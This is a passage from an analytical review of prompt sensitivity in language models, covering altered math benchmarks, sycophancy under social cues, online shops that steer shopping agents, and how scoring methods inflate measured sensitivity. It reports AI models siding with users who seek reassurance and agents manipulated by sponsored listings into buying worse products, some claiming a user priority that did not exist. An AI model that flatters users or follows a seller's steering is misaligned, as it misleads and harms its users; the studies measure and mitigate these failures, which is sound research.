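Here *V* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and *u* is a separate adjustment for each of the 100 templates, because some are harder than others. If *b* is clearly below zero, the model does worse on the new versions. The uncertainty in *b* was estimated by redrawing the 100 templates at random 2,000 times and repeating the calculation each time.

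The new versions had a significant effect on only 8 of the 20 models. They also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each problem by adding their base-10 logarithms. A problem containing 44 and 58 scores 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4, and one containing 4 and 8 scores 1.5. When they added this measure to the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Those four may have had more trouble with the arithmetic than with an unfamiliar problem.

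Every model was tested on the same 100 original problems, so if those had easier numbers than the new versions, all the models would score higher on them. Lower scores on the new versions, even across many models, are therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than they look.

Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompt formats, which changed how the worked examples presented their solutions. For five of the eight models, the effect lost significance under all four. A test on 100 templates can miss a real effect, so these models may still have memorised some problems. But a claim about whether models can reason shouldn't depend on the format of the examples. The models all had fewer than 30 billion parameters and were already old in 2026, and the study did not test the useless clauses.

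The criticism does not apply to those clauses, because the losses there were far larger. GPT-4o lost 32 points, while its scores with the clause had a standard deviation of 4.5 across sets.

#### Altered situations

Changing the numbers in a problem does not change the reasoning needed to solve it. *GSM-SEM* argues that most altered benchmarks have the same weakness, because they keep each problem's facts and relationships and so test whether a model ignores surface details. A harder test changes the situation so that the usual reasoning gives the wrong answer.

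*The Carwash Test, Part II* gives an informal example, the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. It resembles an ordinary question about whether a short trip is worth driving, but the car has to be there to be washed. Of 51 replies from a range of products, 21 failed, 11 clearly passed, and 19 fell into two categories in between.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking in exactly the same words. Four different models would be very unlikely to do this independently. A shared model or a stored reply is more likely, so the four results should perhaps count as one failure. The test also used only one question, with one attempt per setting, and Microsoft's Copilot received a different prompt. It shows that a commercial product in 2026 could still give the standard answer to a non-standard question, but not how common this is or whether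 it has become rarer.

### Social cues

People who ask for advice often reveal the answer they hope for. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, August 2026) measured how much such cues affect whether a model sides with the user. The study tested nine open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of material: open-ended requests for advice, statements that rest on unsupported assumptions, and posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It included only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

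Each item had eight versions. One was neutral, one told the model to judge independently, and the other six added a line in which the user sounded confident, sounded unsure, sought reassurance, claimed that others agreed, expressed distress or invited an opposing view. Huang and colleagues recorded whether each reply sided with the user, then calculated a flip rate for sycophancy: the share of the 28 possible pairs of versions in which the model sided with the user in one version but not the other. A model that sides with the user in seven of the eight versions scores 7 ÷ 28, or 0.25. The highest possible score is 16 ÷ 28, or 0.57, when the replies split evenly.

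Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.234 on the unsupported statements, so two randomly chosen versions of a statement got different verdicts almost a quarter of the time. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.124 on requests for advice, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.118 on the forum posts.

Seeking reassurance had the clearest effect. It raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points and approval of the forum writers by 15. When Huang and colleagues reworded the cue, the increases were 20 and 14 points, so the effect did not depend on one sentence. Distress had a much smaller effect. It raised approval of the writers by about 5 points and barely changed agreement with the statements, raising or lowering it depending on the wording.

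#### Size and steadiness

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, had the lowest average score, but scores varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It was the only model above 14 billion, so its low score could be due to something other than size. Huang and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they tested no commercial models. In the 14-model project described earlier, more capable models were somewhat less affected by hypothetical framing, but the evidence was thin. It is therefore unclear whether the leading models of 2026 resist social cues better than their predecessors.

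A low score also isn't always good, because a model scores zero if it always sides with the user or if it never does. On requests for advice, several models were both very sycophantic and very steady.

#### Changes the user asked for

The last version tells the model to judge independently, so a model that follows this instruction should agree less. On the unsupported statements, agreement fell by 20 points. That fall counts as sensitivity in the score, just as a rise in agreement does when the user seeks reassurance. A model that changed its reply only when told to judge independently would score 0.25 on those items, slightly above Llama-3.2-3B's average.

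The seven agreeable replies would still be a fault in that model, since it should not need an instruction to disagree with an unsupported statement, but following the instruction would correct the fault. By contrast, a user who says "I really need reassurance" gives the model a good reason to be kind, but the verdict should stay the same because the facts of the case have not changed. The effects of individual cues are therefore more informative than the overall score.

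### A shop that promotes some of its products

An agent reads the web pages it visits as part of its prompt, so whoever designs a page influences what the agent does. In *CAVEAT* (September 2026), Li, Epperson and colleagues tested how far an online shop can steer an agent away from what its user asked for. They built nine imitation marketplaces and gave agents requests such as finding the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. Each request had exactly one best product, which met every requirement and was the best on every preference.

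Every task came in two versions with the same products, prices and facts. One version was a neutral shop, and the other was a shop that used eight common sales techniques to promote a random set of products that never included the best one. The techniques included sponsored listings, a biased ranking, discounts, claims of scarcity, and "drip pricing", which reveals part of the cost only later. Nothing in the shop was false, and the agent could find every relevant fact before buying.

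Five models from different families bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the steering ones. Since the request and the best product were the same in both, the extra failures are errors by the user's own criteria. Some are minor, because a laptop that met every requirement but was slightly worse on one preference counted as a failure.

#### Stronger models and more reasoning

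The next table shows how often the GPT models chose the best product in the general store when all eight techniques were on. Each model attempted each of the store's 20 tasks three times.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7% | – | 90.0% |

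GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of GPT-5 were also at the floor, so sensitivity to the shop's presentation has fallen in the newest models. Among the GPT-5.6 models, Luna was the most sensitive, followed by Terra and then Sol, and more reasoning reduced sensitivity further. In GPT-5.5, reasoning beyond medium effort did not reduce it further.

These scores come only from the steering version of the store. A model that could not have found the best product in a neutral store would also score zero, so part of the improvement over GPT-5 may come from greater skill at shopping. The effect of steering is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol. At low effort, it chose the best product every time in the neutral store, so its fall to 51.7% is entirely due to the presentation. On their own, sponsored listings lowered its score to 63.3%, a biased ranking to 75.0%, and drip pricing to 83.3%.

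In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results. In its usual place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. In the sponsored position, they looked at it every time and bought it in 48 of 60 attempts. Being easier to find can't explain such a large change, since agents usually looked at the product in its original place too and still rejected it.

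#### Larger catalogues

When the store had 2,112 products instead of about 70, GPT-5.6 Sol, even at high reasoning effort, chose the best product in 90.0% of attempts in the neutral store but in none of 50 attempts in the steering store. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements. Its 90.0% in the small store is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in a real store, where a search can return thousands of products.

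Li and colleagues also used the large store to test a change in the request itself. They changed only the order in which the user stated two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life in a laptop. No agent found the best product, but most bought the one that, among those they had looked at, was best on the preference stated first. This was true of 45 of 50 agents with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

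This shows that wording still affects a leading 2026 model at high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues treat it as an error because the user stated no priority, yet the agents' explanations claimed that there was one. Favoring the preference mentioned first is easier to defend, because an agent that has found no product best on both counts has to break the tie somehow, and people often mention the more important thing first. The worse mistake was to stop searching while a product that satisfied both preferences was still for sale.

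#### Reducing the errors

Most of these failures could be fixed without a new model. Li and colleagues had the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing, and gave it an optional tool to check whether it had searched enough and settled the important facts before buying anything. Together, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the large store from 0.0% to 80.0%. Its score was 66.7% with only the checking tool and 6.7% with only the written requirements. In the small store, the two changes together raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.7% to 66.7%.

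The method needs a capable model, though. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 4.2% using it on the tasks the researchers gave that model. Further training on the same procedure raised the score to 22.9%.

### Does following instructions more closely make models more sensitive?

Developers train newer models to follow instructions more exactly, which could plausibly make them more sensitive to stray or conflicting instructions, output formats and tool settings. A model that acts on every sentence in its prompt can go wrong because of a sentence that another model would ignore, but it would also behave better when that sentence was a real instruction.

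Direct evidence for this is scarce. The best example is still Khan's test, in which GPT-5 may have followed elaborate rules too literally, but nobody measured how closely it or the older models obeyed them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt sensitivity among the limitations that have stayed the same across OpenAI's models. It reviews published documents and contains no new measurements, so it can't settle whether sensitivity has risen or fallen.

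Other results suggest that strong models often follow instructions too loosely. The reasoning models in *ReasonIF* frequently broke the rules set for their reasoning. Li and colleagues also prompted agents to keep to the user's objective, search broadly and check before buying. Agents that stopped on the first page were not following these instructions exactly. The instructions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score in the small store from 11.7% to 30.0%, less than half of what the full method achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the large store rose only to 13.3%.

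Clear instructions can also make reply quality more consistent. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had an automated agent rewrite requests with technical terms and explicit directions, such as asking for a step-by-step derivation. This reduced the variation in reply quality on programming tasks by 40.7%. The rewritten requests were more specific, so some of that reduction comes from leaving the model fewer choices.

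#### Output formats

A required output format can lower accuracy when a model struggles to follow it. In tests by Długosz and colleagues, Llama-3-8B became much less accurate and left many answers empty when the worked examples presented solutions in an unfamiliar format. They suggest that the model failed because it was trying to solve the problem and follow the format at the same time. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, though, and the strong reasoning models in Ku's law school exam study were no less accurate when they had to reply with a single letter. Strict formats seem to reduce accuracy less than they used to, at least for short answers.

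#### Tools and routing

Tool settings can affect agents in ways that have little to do with following instructions. Li and colleagues noticed that making the checking tool available could lead an agent to search more widely, even before it used the tool. A tool's description is part of the prompt and gives the model information about what the task requires. If a tool for checking purchases leads an agent to check more carefully, the tool is working as intended, but a comparison of prompts would count the change as sensitivity.

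In products that switch between models, wording can also affect which model answers. Afridi and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one of them. The router's choice depends on how complex the request seems, whether it needs tools and what the user has said they want. A small change of wording could therefore send the same question to a different model, and the difference between the answers would then reflect the routing as much as either model's sensitivity. Researchers who fix the model and its reasoning effort avoid this problem, but their results may understate how much wording matters to people who use the product.

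#### Testing for excessive literalness

To test whether closer obedience increases sensitivity, researchers would need to separate instructions a model should follow from text it should ignore. For example, they could ask for the total of an invoice and put "give the answer in euros" either in the user's own request or in an unrelated email that the user has pasted in. A model should follow the instruction only in the first case. If newer models followed it more often in both cases, greater obedience would have made them more sensitive to stray text. If they followed it more often only when the user wrote it, they would have become better at telling whose instructions to follow, even though their answers changed more between prompts.

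## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Much of the sensitivity to instructions and layout measured in small models came from how researchers scored the answers. When a second language model judges whether each reply is correct, average accuracy barely changes from one prompt template to another. But results on individual questions still vary. In the study that best supports the scoring explanation, the model was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others on more than a quarter of the questions.

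### Three ways to score an answer

Log-likelihood scoring, one method for multiple-choice questions, needs no written reply. The software gives the model the prompt, reads the probability of each option letter as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. This can go wrong when the model wouldn't write an option letter next. If the prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B", the most probable next token is "I". The probabilities of A, B, C and D may then all be tiny, and the largest may have little to do with the option the model would choose in a written reply.

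Text matching scores a written reply by a fixed rule. The strictest rule requires the reply to be identical to the reference answer, and looser ones count shared words. Suppose the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". Exact matching gives it no credit. F1, a common measure of word overlap, gives it 0.5 because one of the two words matches. If one prompt leads the model to write numerals and another leads it to write words, its score will change even though its answer means the same thing.

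The third method uses a model judge, which receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. A competent judge would accept "Fifty years". A model judge can handle replies in any form, but it can also make mistakes.

### Prompts that reorder models

Most of the older evidence that prompts can reorder models comes from the first two methods. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million model outputs in all. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, which left roughly 175 to 240 per task. They then measured how well the paraphrases agreed on the ranking of the models, using Kendall's *W*:

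*W* = 12 · Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² ÷ ( *m*²(*n*³ − *n*) )

Here *m* is the number of paraphrases, *n* is the number of models ranked under each paraphrase, *R*ᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks across the paraphrases, and *R̄* is the average of those sums. *W* is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking, and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common, because the sums are then all similar.

*W* was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. For 15 of the 25 tasks, some pair of paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one Flan-T5 model by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger one by 46.

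Mizrahi and colleagues scored the reasoning tasks by exact matching, which they call "somewhat strict" but fair, and the simple tasks with the benchmark's own script. Some of their results look like scoring failures. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two words was longer, it scored 4% under one instruction and 70% under the same instruction with the words in quotation marks. Guessing would give about 50%, so an inability to compare lengths can't explain the 4%. More likely, the script failed to recognise right answers, or the model replied with something other than one of the two words. Mizrahi and colleagues don't investigate this, though they mention an apparent error in the script for another task.

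Rankings were steadier on the reasoning tasks, which were also the ones where every prompt included an example of the expected answer format. That fits the idea that format was part of the problem, although those tests also left out the smallest models.

Some of the older evidence doesn't depend on strict matching. For *DOVE*, a dataset of 250 million model outputs, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) gave small open models about 6,500 versions of each multiple-choice question. The versions combined six styles of option label, seven separators, six orders of the options, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and prompts with or without worked examples. The scoring software counted the option closest in meaning to the model's reply as its answer, so a right answer in an unexpected form could still count. Accuracy still varied by more than 10 points, and the ranking of the models also changed.

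In the most extreme case, an OLMo model's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%, which the order of the options may explain. One of the six orders always put the correct option first, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with any order that always put the correct option elsewhere. If so, the model really was failing, and the failure would have shown up under any scoring method.

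### The same models with a model judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether a different scoring method would remove the sensitivity. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three small commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They had GPT-4o write 12 templates for the multiple-choice benchmarks and 12 for each of the others. The templates changed the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the answer, but not the question.

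The usual scoring used log-likelihood for the three multiple-choice benchmarks, word overlap for NarrativeQA (questions about long stories), and a rule-based comparison of final answers for MATH (competition mathematics). SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no such method. The researchers then scored all six benchmarks with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, changed the most. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (The reported range of 17 points with the judge is inconsistent with that deviation, which allows 12 scores to differ by at most about 2.5 points.) Guessing among four options gives 25%, so under the worst template the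 letter probabilities contained almost no information about the correct answer, even though the model's written answers were right about 90% of the time.

The table shows how well the templates agreed on the ranking of the models, as an average rank correlation between pairs of templates. The first three rows cover only the four open models. The last column comes from a check in which human annotators marked one model's replies on each benchmark.

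| Benchmark | Ranking, usual scoring | Ranking, model judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The model judge made the rankings more stable on every benchmark except MATH, where they were already stable. The scoring rules for MATH simplify expressions and check whether they are equivalent, so they accepted right answers in different forms. Careful rules can therefore keep rankings stable without a model judge.

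On GPQA, the ranking of the four open models still changed considerably, with an average correlation of 0.50. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four would lower the correlation to 0.8, and swapping both the top two and the bottom two would lower it to 0.6. The average rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues included all seven models. Adding models that are clearly better than the rest raises the correlation because their places in the ranking never change, even if the order of the open models is no steadier.

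The multiple-choice results also reflect two changes at once. The model writes a reply instead of being scored on the probabilities of the letters (log-likelihood scoring), and a judge reads that reply. A simple rule that looked for the chosen letter in the written replies might also have removed most of the variation, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The results are strong evidence against log-likelihood scoring with varied templates, but weaker evidence against text matching.

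Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models from 2023. The standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral-7B. They conclude that older models were also fairly steady and that newer ones had no such problem to fix. If they are right, comparing model generations by log-likelihood scoring could show an improvement that users would never have noticed.

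### Stable averages and changing answers

To check the judge, three students marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice questions and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (kappa 0.92 overall). Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA (0.67), where agreement among the students was only slightly higher (0.69).

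According to the students' marks, the model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others on 80 of the 300 questions (27%) across the six benchmarks. On GPQA, this happened for nearly half the questions. Hua and colleagues take the marks as further evidence that templates have minimal effect on correctness, but the marks support a weaker conclusion.

Flips also cancel out for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a point across templates, yet the result changed on 7 of the 50 questions that the students marked. Someone comparing models cares about the stable average, but a user who asks one question may get an answer that depends on the template.

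The 27% includes every question on which even one of the 12 replies deviated, so it is higher than the average flip rate between two templates. On a changed question, two randomly chosen templates disagree 17% of the time if one template differs from the other 11, and 55% of the time if the templates split six to six. Across all questions, the average flip rate was somewhere between 4% and 15%. Judging by the students' marks, roughly 20 to 30% of the variance in correctness on each benchmark was between replies to the same question.

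Some of these changes may not come from the template. The models answered once per template, with greedy decoding, which can still vary between runs. On MATH, each template also came with different worked examples.

### Answers that have to fit a format

Whether a misplaced or oddly worded answer should count as wrong depends on who will use the answer. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates asked for a particular format, such as "Answer: [choice]", but the judge had instructions to consider only which option the model selected. A model could therefore ignore the requested format without losing credit.

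Lenient scoring is right if a person will read the reply. But if a program searches the reply for "Answer:" and doesn't find it, the program will fail even if the answer is good, so its developer would want a test that counts the failure. A lenient judge would also have missed a problem in Romanou and colleagues' programming tests, where the code didn't run because it contained damaged words copied from the prompt.

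For such uses, it would help to report how often each prompt produces a correct answer and how often it produces one in the required form. Log-likelihood scoring provides neither figure, because it isn't based on what the model would write. Its failures matter mainly to people who read benchmark scores or build classifiers that use the probabilities of the answer letters directly.

### Can a judge hide real differences?

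A judge that accepted every reply would give every template the same score, so leniency can make a model look steadier than it is. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier assessment of 13 judges, which found that they tended to be lenient. Leniency is unlikely to explain the ARC-Challenge result, because the students' verdicts matched the judge's almost perfectly there. It is a more serious concern for open-ended replies, where even people disagree about what is correct.

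The choice of judge can also affect how steady a model appears. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when the model judged its own replies and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. For the other six models, the two judges gave nearly identical results.

Judges are language models, so they may also be sensitive to the wording of their own instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two replies to ten questions, with 20 trials for each of two equivalent instructions. The majority choice was the same under both instructions on eight questions for one judge and seven for the other. This is only weak evidence, because there were few questions and some were close calls.

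Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a much larger test, partly in reply to Hua and colleagues, with 25 judges and 880 items. They gave each judge the same item under two wordings of the instruction and repeated each wording to measure run-to-run variation. On all four tasks, rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. The average difference was 3.4 percentage points for choosing the more relevant passage, 4.5 for choosing the better reply, 5.7 for deciding whether a statement was true, and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Much of the last figure comes from the five-point scale. When they grouped the ratings into high and low, the difference fell to 7.4 points.

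None of these tasks involves comparing a reply with a reference answer, which is usually easier. Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's instruction fixed within each benchmark, so the judge's sensitivity to rewording could not have added to the variation between templates. A different instruction might have given somewhat different scores, but the *JudgeSense* results don't undermine the finding that accuracy was stable.

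### Sensitivity that scoring can't explain

The true-or-false task is also a useful test of ordinary prompt sensitivity, because one-word answers leave almost no room for scoring errors. In one pair of instructions, the questions were "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both instructions told the model to answer only yes or no. The table shows how often a model's verdict on 250 statements changed when the wording changed.

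| Model | Same instruction repeated | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Rewording the instructions changed some verdicts from every model in the table, including the 2026 models, although the newest models changed only a few. Some of these changes could come from slight differences in meaning between the paired instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the instructions' structure automatically, but nobody independently confirmed that the pairs were equivalent. Still, given these results, prompt sensitivity is unlikely to come entirely from the scoring.

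The results of Hua and colleagues don't rule this out. They tested mostly small models and no reasoning models, so their study can't show how much the scoring matters for the leading models of 2026. They also didn't alter the questions. Romanou and colleagues did, and found that both strong and weak models performed worse.

### Older size trends in doubt

If the scoring method can produce a standard deviation of 28 points, some older comparisons between model sizes may reflect how well each model's answers fit that method. Larger models could look steadier if they are better at giving only an option letter under any template, or less steady if they vary their phrasing more or explain themselves before answering.

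The trends most open to doubt are those based on probabilities instead of written answers:

- Sun and colleagues' finding that the gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink in larger Flan-T5 models.
- Chatterjee and colleagues' finding that OLMo 7B was more sensitive than OLMo 1B on exam questions.
- Qin and colleagues' finding that sensitivity falls with size, though this one is somewhat safer because their measure ignores uniform shifts in the log-odds.

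The 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues reported for Llama-2-13B deserves similar caution, because much of Llama-2-7B's variation disappeared when a judge scored its answers. This criticism doesn't apply to Zhuo and colleagues' finding that size helped little on open-ended requests, since they already used a model judge there.

Log-likelihood scoring doesn't always exaggerate sensitivity, since ranking fixed options narrowed the gap between templates in Sadrieh's experiments.

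Hua and colleagues tested only one size from each open family, so their results can't supply the missing trend. A fair test would have several sizes of one family write their answers, then score the same replies by text matching and with a judge. It should also repeat each prompt to separate the effect of rewording from run-to-run variation. In the Qwen3 rows of the table above, much of the apparent improvement from 8B to 32B came from a drop in that variation. The share of verdicts that changed after rewording fell from 14.8% to 4.8%, but the share that changed on simple repetition fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, so the excess due to rewording fell only from 6.0 to 4.4 points. Subtraction can understate the sensitivity of a noisy model, so the true benefit of scale may be larger than that.

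## Is lower sensitivity more than a by-product of higher accuracy?

Lower sensitivity is more than a by-product of higher accuracy for some prompt changes, but accuracy explains most of the difference between strong and weak models in how often their answers flip. Even after adjusting for accuracy, the best commercial models of 2025 were steadier than others when the answer options were reordered or stray characters surrounded the question. There is little sign that more accurate models are less affected by damaged words, or that a larger size makes open models steadier than expected from their accuracy.

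Users benefit when a model's answers flip less often, whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting how the model will behave outside the test. A model that is consistent only because it is accurate will lose that consistency on harder questions.

### Why accuracy limits variation

If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, its right-or-wrong score (1 or 0) has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.02 at 98%, so a very accurate model's score can vary only a little.

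The same quantity determines how far a change of prompt can move the score. Suppose a new wording lowers the log-odds of a correct answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 0.4 on every question. A model that was right 60% of the time on each question drops about 10 points, to 50.1%. A model that was right 98% of the time drops just under 1 point, to 97.0%. For small changes, the loss is roughly the fall in log-odds multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). The second model therefore appears about ten times less sensitive when measured by accuracy, even though the log-odds fell equally for both.

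In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), accuracy varied across prompts on every memory and self-control task except digit span, which involves repeating a list of digits. The models did almost perfectly on digit span, so prompts had little room to change their accuracy, and the stable scores don't show that prompt wording is harmless on that task.

The effect also appears across prompts, not just across models. Xie and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed. They call this a scaling law. Some of the pattern may reflect better prompts, but because the scores have a maximum, such a pattern would appear even if every prompt were equally sensitive.

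Dividing by accuracy doesn't remove the problem. In the example above, the robustness ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents would be 0.84 for the weaker model and 0.99 for the stronger one. Their consistency score would be 0.04 for an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task and 0.92 for one with a 98% chance. They acknowledge that their way of separating reliability from accuracy is a subjective choice.

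### Losses measured in log-odds

Converting accuracies to log-odds before comparing them removes much of the compression near 100%. The next table applies this conversion to the multiple-choice results of Romanou and colleagues, whose prompt edits ranged from typos to added personas. Each entry is the fall in log-odds caused by the most damaging edit in its group, calculated from the average accuracy over six benchmarks.

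| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
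| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.65 |

Damaged words lowered the log-odds by 0.30 to 0.45 in every model, with no sign that the drop was smaller in more accurate models. Qwen3-32B was nearly twice as accurate as Llama-3.1-8B on the unaltered questions, but its log-odds fell slightly more.

With padding, however, accuracy can't explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B. The two models had almost the same accuracy on unaltered prompts, but padding lowered Qwen's accuracy about seven times as much as Claude's. This comparison is uncertain because Claude's score probably includes replies that the software failed to read, so its real accuracy may have been higher than Qwen's.

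Comparing the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models avoids that difficulty, since they share a size and much of their design. When the prompts included worked examples, Llama-3.1 scored 63.4% and Llama-3.3 scored 67.7%. Adding a persona lowered the log-odds by 0.60 for Llama-3.1 and by 0.02 for Llama-3.3. That difference is far too large to come from four points of accuracy, so Llama-3.3 had become less sensitive to personas in its own right.

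These figures are approximate because the benchmarks contain both easy and hard questions. An edit has little effect on the score for a question that a model almost always or almost never gets right, so the log-odds of the average accuracy fall by less than the log-odds on a typical question.

### Flips compared with chance

The change in accuracy between two prompts understates how many answers flip when some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, because these flips cancel out. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) counts every flip and compares the total with the number expected from accuracy alone.

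Suppose a model's accuracy is *a* under one prompt and *b* under another. If its errors fell on questions at random each time, it would be right under one prompt and wrong under the other on a fraction *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) of the questions. Kappa is

κ = 1 − (observed flip rate ÷ flip rate expected by chance).

It is 1 if the model never flips, 0 if it flips as often as random errors would, and negative if it flips more often.

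Ku's law school exam study provides the numbers needed to calculate kappa for eight reasoning models. Each model answered 1,037 questions, first with the options in their original order and then with the options shuffled.

| Model | Observed flips | Flips expected by chance | Observed ÷ expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 31 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
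| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 42 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| QwQ-32B | 64 | 131 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 259 | 483 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32 | 58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| R1 Distill 7B | 308 | 508 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The distilled 7B model flipped 62 times as often as GPT-5. Accuracy accounts for most of this gap, because random errors alone would have made the 7B model flip about 21 times as often. Relative to the flips expected from random errors, the 7B model's rate was still about three times GPT-5's.

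The large open models have almost no advantage over the small ones once accuracy is taken into account. DeepSeek-R1 flipped on 25 questions and its distilled 7B version on 308, but relative to chance the two are close, at 0.50 and 0.61. Kimi K2 Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, does slightly worse on this measure than the distilled 8B Llama model.

#### How much a count of five can show

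GPT-5's ratio is based on only five flips. If flips occur independently, a count of five is compatible with an underlying average from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the ratio could be as low as 0.07 or as high as 0.47, which is close to DeepSeek-R1's 0.50. If the two models had the same underlying ratio, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Pooling the three commercial models gives a firmer result. Together they flipped 23 times against an expected 97, a ratio of 0.24 with an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.35. The ratio for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking together is 0.53. All the models answered the same questions, so their flips may not be fully independent, but the difference between the commercial and open models is unlikely to be due to chance.

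Ku ran each order only once, so these flips include run-to-run variation as well as any effect of the order. The commercial models were steadier overall, but the data can't show how much of that came from lower sensitivity to order.

### Kappa near the ceiling

Kappa becomes unstable when a model makes very few errors. Ku also tested the models on a newer exam with 77 questions. Claude Opus 4 missed one question with the original order and a different one after shuffling. It was right both times on the other 75, but its kappa was −0.01 because almost exactly two flips would be expected by chance at that accuracy. On the ten older exams, its kappa was 0.74. If the two errors had fallen on the same question, kappa on the newer exam would have been 1. Kappa is undefined for a model with no errors, since the observed and expected flips are both zero.

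Kappa also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If the model always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong, switching prompts never changes whether an answer is right, and kappa is 1. If every question is equally difficult, results under two prompts agree only about as often as expected by chance, and kappa is about 0. Changing the mix of questions can therefore change kappa even when the model stays the same.

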